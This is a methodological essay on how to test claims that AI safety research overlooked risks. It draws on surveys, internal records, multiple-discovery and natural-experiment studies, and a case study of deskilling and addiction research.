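
### Knowing about a problem and choosing another

Surveys can help distinguish ignorance of a topic from a deliberate choice not to work on it, which counts of papers cannot do. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may carry out a request exactly as stated and still produce a result nobody intended. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they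 did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher with these views might never publish on the problem but would not have overlooked it.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked people in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 research areas on importance and tractability, meaning how readily further work would bring progress. Comparing such ratings with counts of papers would make a neglect claim more precise. Researchers may have avoided an important but intractable area because they saw no way to make progress, but that explanation would not work for an area that the same researchers rated highly on both.

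Two ratings of the same risk can also conflict. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts for their top three concerns, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24. When experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise, it ranked twentieth. Someone could cite the first ranking to argue that the risk deserves more research, or the second to argue that it doesn't. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own expertise more striking, or that the severity scale left out something they care about. The experts knew of the risk once they had the list, but disagreed about how much it mattered.

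### What internal documents can prove

A document from the time has a major advantage over a later interview because its author did not know what would happen next. For example, GCHQ's secret reports showed when its staff had invented public-key encryption, so nobody had to rely on Ellis's memory.

Internal records can also be good evidence that a group was unaware of a topic. People have fewer reasons to hold back in a private meeting than in a published paper, so their silence there is stronger evidence. Suppose an aware group would have a 10% chance of leaving a findable trace in print but a 70% chance of leaving one in the minutes of its meetings. If the group was initially as likely to be aware as not, finding no trace in print would lower the probability of awareness only to 47%, while finding none in the minutes would lower it to 23%.

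A topic's absence from minutes is evidence of neglect only if the minutes are reasonably complete. Documents released through a lawsuit or a leak are usually incomplete, because somebody chose them to support a case. If lawyers go through 10,000 messages and publish the 20 most damaging, those 20 may prove that certain employees knew of a risk, but not how widely other employees shared the worry. If the lawyers were looking for something else, a topic's absence from the 20 would mean almost nothing.

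"The company knew" can mean several things. An engineer's memo that nobody opened shows that someone at the company had thought of the risk, but not that its managers had. An investigator needs to find out who wrote a document, who read it and what they did next. If a team changed its product a week after receiving a warning, that is strong evidence that people read it and took it seriously.

Some organisations refuse to release their records. In American civil trials, a judge may tell the jury to assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case. Lawyers call this adverse inference, and it relies on the fact that people usually produce evidence that helps them. The inference is less reliable when an AI company turns down an academic's request, because the company has no duty to cooperate and may refuse all such requests to protect trade secrets or its employees' privacy,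 whatever the files contain. A refusal would be more suspicious if the company had already released similar files on other risks.

Public statements by insiders are easier to obtain than company files, but they prove less. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

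These statements are good evidence of what two researchers believed in September 2026. They do not reveal a danger that Anthropic had kept secret, since AI researchers had discussed extinction openly for years, and Grace's first survey, in 2016, included a question about it. To show that a company's staff knew of a particular risk before anyone published it, an investigator would need a record from before the publication.

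Testimony can be more informative about how a company works. A former OpenAI employee described staff checking drafts for unflattering implications, a practice that readers of the published papers could not have seen. But one person's account can't establish how often such checks stopped a paper, or on which topics. A company's log of submitted drafts could, if it recorded each draft's subject and whether reviewers approved, delayed or rejected it. If reviewers had rejected 30% of drafts about harm from current products and 5% of the rest, a shortage of papers on such harm would be poor evidence that the staff had overlooked it.

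### Finding people who wrote nothing

Interviews can reach researchers who worked on a topic without publishing any results. Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022), in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, explain why such people are hard to find. Authors, editors and reviewers tend to prefer positive results, so failed research often stays unpublished. Negative results that are published take longer to appear and receive fewer citations, at least in some fields. Lehmann and colleagues therefore chose interviews for their study of failure.

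Suppose a team spent a year trying to measure whether chatbots change people's political opinions, found nothing clear and moved on without publishing. A literature search would miss their work, and so would interviews limited to people who had published on manipulation. Rejected grant applications and old project pages are better places to find people to interview. Asking each interviewee to suggest others also helps, but colleagues, funders and friends overlap so much in AI safety that the suggestions may keep leading back to the same people.

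Lehmann and colleagues also note that people often change their goals when they realise they are failing. A researcher may then describe a project by its final aim. The team in the example might remember studying how chatbots argue, because that was the part they managed to publish. Their original proposal would show they had set out to study manipulation.

### Remembering what one knew

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was and how likely they had thought it was beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It affects honest people too, so an interviewer cannot avoid it by choosing trustworthy witnesses.

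False memories of foresight could greatly distort a study of neglect. For example, after an AI system causes a scandal, an interviewer might ask 100 safety researchers whether they had thought of the risk beforehand. Perhaps 20 of them had, and 18 of those say so. If a quarter of the other 80 wrongly remember having thought of it, another 20 will say yes. The interviewer would then report that 38% had foreseen the problem, nearly twice the true share, and more than half of those claiming foresight would be mistaken.

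Other witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts. A researcher who claims to have seen a danger early may gain a reputation for good judgement. An employee may prefer to say that nobody knew, because prior knowledge could count against the company in court. Someone who left after a quarrel may exaggerate how many people knew. Interviewers can reduce these biases by speaking to people whose interests conflict and by giving extra weight to statements that embarrass the speaker, such as Ellis's admission that GCHQ had failed to anticipate a major class of public-key methods.

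The order of questions matters too, because an interviewer who begins by asking about manipulation suggests the answer. It is better to ask first which risks worried the person in, say, early 2024, and to mention manipulation only if it doesn't come up. The interviewer can then ask what the person did about the worry. Someone who was worried at the time may have warned a colleague, changed an experiment or drafted a proposal, and any of these could have left a dated email or file. If two people remember discussing the risk at the same meeting, the interviewer can question them separately and compare their accounts.

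Hindsight cannot distort an answer recorded before the outcome was known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round of questions, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040. Because the institute kept the earlier answers, researchers can check what the panellists used to think without relying on their memories.

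Such a panel can only preserve answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, so it is worth including an open question in every round. In about 0.3% of the free-text answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected, or roughly 11 answers, researchers worried that AI-generated text and images will contaminate the data used to train later systems. If that turns out to do serious damage, those answers will show that a few AI researchers were worried about it by July 2024, even if they never published on it.

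## Whether other researchers would have found it sooner

A researcher can publish a finding first and still make little difference to when the field learns of it. Suppose a researcher in Jakarta posts a warning about an AI system on 1 March, and a team in London has the same warning ready for release on 22 March. The researcher in Jakarta deserves the credit, but without her the field would have waited only three weeks longer.

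A critic who says that a more varied field would have raised a topic sooner has to estimate when different researchers would have raised it. One way is to imagine removing someone who found the topic and estimate how long everyone else would have taken. Critics of AI safety usually want to imagine adding people who were never in the field and estimate how much time they would have saved. That is harder to test, because nobody can look up what those people would have published.

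### Discoveries made more than once

In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961. He later noted that scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had been pointing out the pattern for a century and a half (Merton 1963).

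*Classics in Historiography of Science* explains Merton's argument with the example of the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, but other people made them again, so they can't have depended on his particular mind. Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once would be the exception that needs explaining. If he was right, someone would eventually have raised a neglected topic, no matter who worked in the field.

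But other researchers may take many years to make the same discovery. Secret research is unusually good evidence of how long they take, because the open literature developed much as it would have if the secret discovery had never happened. GCHQ had the idea of public-key encryption about six years before it appeared in print, and IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before outsiders published it. Both ideas would belong on a list of independent discoveries like Merton's, but the public would have had them that much sooner if GCHQ and IBM had published at once.

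Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that only one person discovered, so they cannot show how common multiples are. The person who compiles the list also has to decide which findings are the same. Hill and Stein (2025) give an example from economics in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Many papers estimate how raising the minimum wage affects employment, often in close succession, but their methods and settings differ so much that the first paper doesn't necessarily pre-empt the others.

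Claims about the harms of AI are at least as open-ended. A blogger might remark that chatbots flatter people, and a year later researchers might measure how flattery changes users' decisions. A reviewer could count these as one discovery made twice or as two discoveries, depending on how loosely the reviewer describes them. Describing a finding loosely enough can therefore make it seem inevitable.

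### Scientists who came second

Hill and Stein wanted cases in which two teams had clearly reached the same result, so they studied research on protein structures. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape can take months or years, but there is only one right answer. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which hides it until publication, usually two to six months later. If one team's structure becomes public while a rival's is already in the archive but still hidden, the rival must have finished without seeing the first team's.

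Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University uploaded a nearly identical structure a week later. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, so without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about two months later.

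These teams lost less by coming second than scientists expect. About 85% of their projects still led to a publication, and the papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. When Hill and Stein described such a race to 822 structural biologists, the biologists predicted 59% fewer citations for the second team.

The split of citations also depended on reputation. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A critic who uses citations to work out who found something first could therefore pick the wrong team, especially if the first team was little known.

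Only about 5% of the projects were in a race this close. That may not count against Merton, because many other teams may have been at an earlier stage and changed their plans when somebody else published. Hill and Stein looked at teams that were beaten after collecting their data but before uploading a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams beaten at the last moment, and tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Without the winner, they would probably have published a simpler paper earlier. Most fields have no archive like this one, and a team that gives up after being beaten may leave no trace.

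### What a short gap implies

If two teams work independently, the time between their discoveries is how much later the discovery would have come without the first team. The gap between publication dates overstates this delay if the second team slowed down or changed direction after the first team published, and understates it if the second team learned something from the first.

The gap is also a clue to how much time extra researchers would have saved. Suppose that 20 researchers each have a 1% chance per month of noticing a problem, independently of one another. The average wait until one of them notices is about five months:

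average wait = 1 / (number of researchers × monthly chance) = 1 / (20 × 0.01) = 5 months

After that, 19 people are left, and the next one to find it takes another 5.3 months on average. A gap of only a week or two would suggest that the field was noticing things faster than that, so extra people could have saved little time. But one gap is weak evidence, because even with an average of 5.3 months, about 17% of gaps would be shorter than a month.

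How much time newcomers save depends on how likely they are to notice something that the others miss.

| Who looks for the problem | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 researchers with a 1% monthly chance each | 5 months |
| The same 20, plus 5 more with a 1% chance each | 4 months |
| The same 20, plus 5 people with a 10% chance each | 1.4 months |
| 20 researchers with no chance of noticing, plus 5 people with a 10% chance each | 2 months |

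With five more people from the same background, the field would notice the problem a month sooner. With five more who each have a 10% chance of noticing it, perhaps because they use AI in a language the others can't read, the field would notice it more than three months sooner. In the last row, the field would never have noticed the problem without the newcomers.

The critic therefore needs a reason to think the missing researchers would have noticed this particular problem. The critic has an obvious one if a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Bengali and the missing researchers speak Bengali. But if the chatbot gives the same answers in every language, researchers in Dhaka would have been no better placed to notice than researchers in London.

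Two groups may also publish close together because the same event made the finding possible for both. For example, the 2023 and 2024 papers on weak safeguards in languages other than English tested recently released chatbots, so even a very varied field could not have tested them much earlier.

### Difference-in-differences

Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who takes part in a field, come closer to showing what happens when different people join it. But the amount of work on a topic can change for many other reasons. Researchers usually correct for this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group that the event did not affect.

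Here is an invented example, in which one university begins to admit women and another does not.

| Papers on gender per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University that begins to admit women | 20 | 36 | +16 (80%) |
| Comparison university | 10 | 15 | +5 (50%) |

The estimated effect of the women's arrival is 16 − 5 = 11 papers a year. A before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 16.

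This calculation assumes that, if the first university had not admitted women, it would have changed as much as the comparison university did. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

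They also have to decide whether "as much" means the same number of papers or the same percentage. The comparison university's output grew by 50%. If the first university's output would also have grown by 50% without admitting women, it would have reached 30 papers, and the effect of admitting them would be 6 papers instead of 11. The estimates differ this much because the two universities started with different numbers of papers.

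The method can also fail if researchers start to change their work before the event because they know it is coming. The estimated effect would be too small if the event influenced the comparison group, for example if its members read the new papers and took up the topic.

### Universities that began to admit women

Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 men-only American universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. They could compare changes at universities that had already switched with changes at those that hadn't, because the universities switched in different years.

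Historians say these universities began admitting women because applications were falling. Strong students no longer wanted to attend a college without women, and administrators wanted those students back. This makes it less likely that the universities changed because their professors were already becoming interested in gender as the women's movement grew. Truffa and Wong also found that a university's gender-related research in 1960 did not predict when it would start admitting women.

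A paper counted as gender-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "female" or "mother". Three to six years after a university began admitting women, its researchers were publishing 44% more of these papers than they otherwise would have. On average, every 79 additional women students led to one more gender-related paper a year.

Universities also hired more women after the switch, but the change in the share of women among researchers explains only 6% of the effect. Researchers who had been there all along, most of them men, increased their gender-related papers by 57%. Truffa and Wong found several signs of how this happened. Universities offered more courses on gender. In psychology, where professors often use students as research subjects, the increase was mostly in experimental work. Some of the new papers also had women as co-authors.

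The 44% covers more than research about gender. Truffa and Wong's assistants read 540 of the papers and judged that 66% were about a gender topic, and that another 29% were about something else but compared the sexes or included both as subjects. The second group included a study of how tobacco smoke and gas cooking at home affect nonsmokers' breathing. In medicine, studying both sexes may matter as much as studying new topics. If researchers test a drug only on men, they can miss its effects on women however many papers they publish.

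Earlier studies, including work by Koning and colleagues, found that advances in women's health tend to go together with more women in research. Truffa and Wong describe this evidence as correlational. Women may have chosen to work in areas where research on women's health was already growing, in which case the advances would have come without them. The switch to admitting women is better evidence because individual researchers did not choose when it happened.

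Truffa and Wong measured how much research there was, not how early it came. If research on a topic is growing steadily at a rate of g per year, one can convert an increase of 44% into a head start:

years gained = ln(1.44) / ln(1 + g)

At a growth rate of 5% a year, a 44% increase gives a head start of about seven and a half years. The safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted roughly doubled each year from 2020 to 2025, and at that rate the head start is only about six months. The same effect on researchers could therefore make a large difference in an established science and a small one in AI safety. The formula doesn't work if nobody is working on the topic, because there is nothing for the 44% to increase.

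### Soviet scientists in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

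Some American mathematicians gained access to Soviet ideas they had lacked for years. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A visiting Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems. Diaconis might have made progress much sooner if the two countries' mathematicians had talked to each other, but his story comes from a newspaper, and newspapers tend to print the most striking stories.

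To measure the effect on American mathematicians in general, Borjas and Doran calculated how closely the subjects of each one's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. They compared how the output of those with high and low overlap changed after 1992. Those with high overlap had the most to learn from the newcomers, but they also had to compete with them for jobs and space in journals.

Competition seems to have had the larger effect. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose subjects matched the Soviet mix perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than one whose subjects were unrelated to it, a loss of about a third of the average American's 6.8 papers. Hardly anyone had a perfect match, though. Of the ten Americans with the most papers, the one with the greatest overlap had a correlation of 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers. The newcomers' own papers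 roughly made up for the Americans' losses, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total. In a later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, they again found little sign that scientists already in the country became more productive.

These results measure the number of papers, not how soon topics came up. They do show that newcomers keep working on their old subjects. In the ten most Soviet-leaning subjects, émigrés' share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12%, compared with less than 4% in the most American ones. If AI safety funders admitted many people with different interests but did not increase the number of jobs, we should expect more work on the newcomers' topics and less on others. A critic who says the field would then notice some dangers sooner should also ask which ones it would notice later.

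In *Immigration and Ideas*, Ganguli (2015) asked whether migrants drew American attention to work that Soviet scientists had already published. A 2012 conference version, *Immigration & Ideas*, matched 1,224 Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with papers by scientists who did not move there. The papers in each pair came from the same year and had similar citation records before the move.

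After the move, the migrants' papers each gained about 0.03 more American citations a year than the matched papers. The papers were about eleven years old on average and had collected only 1.3 American citations each, or roughly 0.12 a year. The gain was about a quarter of that very low rate, and it faded after a few years. In physics, it was close to zero over the longer of the two periods Ganguli examined. Ganguli suggests that this may be because Russian physics institutes were among the first to get internet access, so their ideas could spread without anyone moving.

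Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (2014), a summary of later results, adds that most of the increase went to papers that were already highly cited before the Soviet collapse. Work that Americans could already read in translation or in international journals also benefited more. Migrants seem to have been better at getting colleagues to read well-known work than obscure papers. This is discouraging for a critic who thinks AI safety researchers have missed an obscure early warning.

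Even so, Americans sometimes missed important Soviet results that they could have read. Borjas and Doran cite a radiation belt around the Earth that NASA announced as a new discovery in January 1962, although Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, report that the Soviet opening led teams to grow more after 1990 in the parts of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in other parts. Citations of earlier Soviet work also rose more in those parts. Researchers may need collaborators as well as access to use unfamiliar work.

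### The scientific boycott after 1914

The First World War had the opposite effect, because it cut scientists off from one another. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its partners. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how this affected research, using 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

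Compared with citations of work from home, citations of recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, more likely because scientists did not know about the new papers than because they refused to cite them. Iaria and colleagues found that citations of enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately, and scientists who were boycotting their enemies out of anger would presumably have stopped citing those papers too.

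The same test could help separate ignorance from dislike in AI safety. If researchers in the hubs cite a group's English papers as often as anyone else's but almost never cite its Portuguese papers, that is probably because they don't read the Portuguese papers, not because they dislike the group.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign work with those who had relied on the best work from their own country. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had depended on research from the enemy side, fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had not. Across all fields and countries, the scientists who had depended on enemy research also introduced fewer new terms and produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike, which suggests that the two sides were drifting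 towards different subjects.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out as explanations. They compared fields within the same alliance, left out the chemists, who had done much of the work on weapons, and used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether the scientists who relied on foreign research had died more often. The result held, which is good evidence that a field can discover less when it loses contact with other researchers. It does not show that the missing discoveries were on topics only foreigners would have thought of.

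### How far these results apply to AI safety

None of these natural experiments concerned AI. Truffa and Wong exclude computer science from their main analysis because computer scientists seldom wrote about gender, but the result holds when they include every field.

The scientists in the studies of Soviet and wartime science faced much stronger barriers than AI safety researchers do today. Soviet officials opened letters to American mathematicians, whereas a researcher in Nairobi can now read a preprint from Berkeley the day it comes out and post a reply. A paper's language and its author's reputation can still keep people from reading it. But a study of people who could not get one another's journals probably exaggerates how much being in different cities hinders researchers today.

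Truffa and Wong's study is closer, because it measured what researchers chose to study. But the link between the newcomers and the topic was unusually direct, since research on women increased after women arrived. Anyone applying the result to AI safety should look for topics with a similar link, such as how well safety measures work in the newcomers' languages. The study supports much less strongly the idea that people from elsewhere would have been quicker to notice a fault in how models reason.

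It also suggests that contact matters at least as much as membership. Most of the increase came from men who stayed in their jobs and met different students and colleagues. A new AI safety institute in Nairobi might produce a lot of work on local problems without changing what anyone in London studies. Bringing more people from Nairobi to London, or sending Londoners to Nairobi for a year, might affect the hubs more.

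### A possible study of AI safety

The most practical natural experiment would be the opening of fellowships or institutes outside the hubs. A researcher could compare how the topics of local AI safety work changed in cities where they opened and in similar cities where they opened later or not at all. Cities that were finalists for an institute and narrowly lost would be useful comparisons, because they had probably attracted similar interest.

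Before looking at the results, the researcher should choose some topics that local people might notice sooner, such as scams in a regional language, and some where location ought to make no difference, such as the mathematics of interpretability. If research on both kinds increases equally, the institute has probably produced more research overall without changing what people notice.

The study should record the number of papers on each topic and the date the topic was first clearly stated, since a topic can receive more papers without coming up any earlier. It should also separately count papers by newcomers, by local researchers already there before the opening, and by their collaborators in the hubs. Truffa and Wong could find how much incumbents changed only because they separated them from new arrivals.

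Several things could produce a misleading result:

- Funders may choose cities where interest in AI safety is already growing, so that the work would have increased anyway.
- An institute may pay for particular topics. The study would then measure the effect of the money instead of the effect of having different people.
- A popular chatbot may become available in the local language in the same year and give everyone something new to study.
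- An institute may put local research online in English for the first time, so that a search finds more work although people are doing no more than before.
- Successful fellows may move to London or San Francisco. The study should keep counting them under the city where they started.
- Researchers in the comparison cities may read the new papers and take up the same topics, which would hide part of the effect.

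The greatest practical difficulty is the small number of papers. Suppose that researchers in a typical city publish two papers a year on the topic. That makes eight in the four years before an institute opens, and an effect as large as Truffa and Wong's would raise the next four years' total to about 11.5. Totals this small vary a good deal by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 27 cities with an institute and as many without:

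2.8² × (1/8 + 1/11.5 + 1/8 + 1/8) / (ln 1.44)² ≈ 27

The four fractions represent the chance variation in the four totals (before and after, in each group of cities), and 2.8 is the standard multiplier for this level of certainty. The real number would probably be higher, because papers from the same group often come in bursts.

Rejected applications may be a more promising source. If funders in the hubs have kept the proposals they rejected, those proposals are dated records of what absent researchers wanted to study. Someone could take the topics the field later considered important and check how early each one appears in rejected and accepted proposals. Among thousands of rejected proposals, a few will anticipate an important topic by luck, so it would be more useful to compare the rates in the two groups. If 6% of rejected applicants from outside the hubs had proposed such a topic at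 least a year before the field published on it, compared with 2% of accepted applicants, the critics would have direct evidence that the field had turned away people who would have started sooner.

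## One claim examined: AI dependence and loss of skill

In May 2026, Chalkidis and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen used two keyword searches to support their claim that AI safety work overlooks deskilling and addiction. The searches mainly measure how much the field published on these topics. The rest of the claim depends on studies of harm, older warnings about automation, and what AI companies have disclosed.

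### The two searches

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documents that companies published about seven families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025, such as technical reports and system cards (safety reports on particular models). They read each match to check that the keyword had the relevant meaning, and counted a topic as considered if the company discussed it, tested for it or meant to reduce it. Companies considered discrimination and hate speech from the start and gave more attention to weapons and cyberattacks over time, but the search found little on deskilling or addiction.

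The other search covered titles and abstracts at three large machine-learning conferences and five on language technology, which together published about 18,000 papers in 2025. Of these, more than 2,000 matched a term for safety, but only 10 concerned cognitive or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling in any year and two on addiction. One, from 2023, is about suggesting breaks to users, and the other is a 2025 position paper that calls for regulation to prevent "digital heroin".

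Their appendix lists three search terms for deskilling ("offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation") and five for addiction ("addiction", "addictive", "over-reliance", "dopamine" and "dependence"). None of these matches "skill atrophy" or the unhyphenated "overreliance". The unhyphenated spelling appears in the title of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which argues that people who let AI do their thinking risk losing both their skills and the motivation to solve problems alone.

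The search could have missed at least one relevant passage for this reason. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one of the company documents that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched, OpenAI wrote that dependency on the model may keep users from developing new skills or even "lead to the loss of important skills". The passage describes deskilling but uses the words "overreliance" and "dependency", so it matches none of the eight terms.

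The conference search is harder to check, because Chalkidis and Søgaard replaced some of the listed terms with narrower ones and give only a few examples. Narrowing them was reasonable, because machine-learning researchers use "offload" for moving data between chips and "dependence" for statistical relationships, so the listed terms would have returned many irrelevant papers. But nobody can repeat the count without the final terms. They also say there were too many papers to check the matches by hand, although the 10 on cognitive and mental health could be checked in an afternoon.

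Nobody has measured the search's recall. If it was 20%, as in Blair and Maron's study of lawyers, and there were 13 papers on deskilling, the search would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.8^13). Even 13 papers in four years would be very few.

The choice of conferences matters more. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not search CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, although one of the studies they rely on appeared there in 2025. That study surveyed more than 300 knowledge workers and found that those who relied more on AI assistants reported less critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard did search FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and report similar trends there, but their bibliography includes two FAccT papers from 2025 on psychological harm from chatbots.

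Another count supports the same conclusion. Among papers from eleven institutions, Strauss and colleagues found about 22 on behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery, but none on addiction or relationships with chatbots. Their search terms included "addictive" but no word such as "companion", so the lack of results is better evidence of a gap in research on addiction than on relationships.

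The claim that the field published little is therefore well supported for the main machine-learning and language conferences, but much less certain for the field as a whole. A count that included CHI, preprints and companies' research posts could overturn the broader claim, especially if critics and defenders agreed beforehand which of that work counts as AI safety.

### How much attention was due

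Chalkidis and Søgaard do not calculate what share of research the two risks deserve. They point to how people use chatbots, but their sources differ. In a 2025 ranking that drew mainly on Reddit posts, therapy and companionship came first. In a report that economists wrote with OpenAI, practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78% of ChatGPT use. People who post about their chatbot on Reddit may be unusually attached to it.

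Two figures can serve as rough yardsticks. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up 2% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted. The same two risks make up 7% of the entries in the current version of the MIT repository, according to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The table compares both figures with the 10 papers, assuming a total of 2,000 safety papers, and shows how the attention ratio changes if the search missed some papers.

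| Recall of the search | Relevant papers in 2025 | Share of safety papers | Ratio, using incidents | Ratio, using listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 20 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 40 | 2% | 1 | 0.29 |

If recall is 25%, the shortage disappears by one yardstick but remains large by the other. Reading a random sample of the 18,000 abstracts could test this. If none of 1,350 sampled abstracts concerned these risks, the 3/n rule would put the total number of such abstracts below about 40. But neither yardstick is good, because incident databases record few slow harms and lists of risks do not measure damage.

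Studies of the harm itself are more useful, and they are stronger for skills than for addiction. Most of the experiments concern people who were still learning:

- *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams without it than students in a control group.
- In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI did better at data-science tasks but were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills.
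- In a 2026 study of 52 novice programmers by Shen and Tamkin, those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, without working significantly faster.

The best evidence that people lose skills they already have, rather than fail to learn new ones, comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that their tumour detection rate was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. The underlying study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. It also covers only one task, which doctors perform repeatedly, so the result may not apply to someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for help with a letter.

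Much of the remaining evidence comes from one-time surveys in which heavy users of AI report or show less critical thinking. This may be because people who already dislike difficult thinking use AI more. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that socioeconomic status and surroundings often influence both technology use and cognitive performance. It also finds a lack of studies that follow people over time, particularly adults and professionals.

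Evidence on addiction is thinner. Addiction to AI is not yet a recognised diagnosis, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that nobody has good data on how common it is. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment to it, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026). ChatGPT had reached 700 million users by mid-2025, so that would be about a million people. Some of them may be in serious trouble, but attachment is not the same as addiction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites studies in which AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while.

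Even if both harms are serious, AI safety researchers may not be the right people to study both. Psychologists and doctors are better placed to measure whether someone has lost a skill, but changing how a model behaves is work for machine-learning researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training assistants to ask questions that make users think, as well as giving answers. They tried a simple version by giving a DeepSeek model a short instruction, and it then asked for more input on tasks such as choosing a recipe. They did not test it on users, so nobody knows whether it would preserve their skills. Such a test would be a natural project for the field, but the lack of papers on deskilling at its main conferences suggests that hardly anyone there is running one.

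There is therefore a good case that deskilling deserved more attention than it got, though nobody can say how much more. Whether addiction did too is still an open question. A trial that followed experienced workers for several years and regularly tested them without AI could settle much of the question about deskilling. If their skills returned after a week of practice, deskilling would need less attention than Chalkidis and Søgaard suppose. A mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* instead predicts a sudden and irreversible loss of skill once AI becomes capable enough, but a trial would have to show whether people behave that way. For addiction, the most useful evidence would be a survey of how many users try to cut down and fail.

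### What the field already knew

OpenAI's remark about lost skills shows that somebody at a leading AI company had thought of the risk by March 2023. In response, the company added warnings to its documentation, trained the model to hedge and to refuse some requests more firmly, and asked developers who used GPT-4 to explain its limitations. These measures might stop users from trusting a wrong answer, but they would do little for someone whose skills fade because the answers are usually right.

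OpenAI later studied emotional dependence directly, in a 2025 trial with the MIT Media Lab that followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. The trial shows that OpenAI was looking for the problem, though not that the extra time caused the loneliness, since lonely people may also chat more. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the trial, but neither of their searches could have counted it, because it appeared as a preprint and not in a model's documentation or at one of the conferences.

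Awareness of the risk of AI dependence extended well beyond one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists "risks to human autonomy" among the main risks of AI and cites early evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the report's release to 3 February. Chalkidis and Søgaard published their claim three months later, and the report is not among their 99 references.

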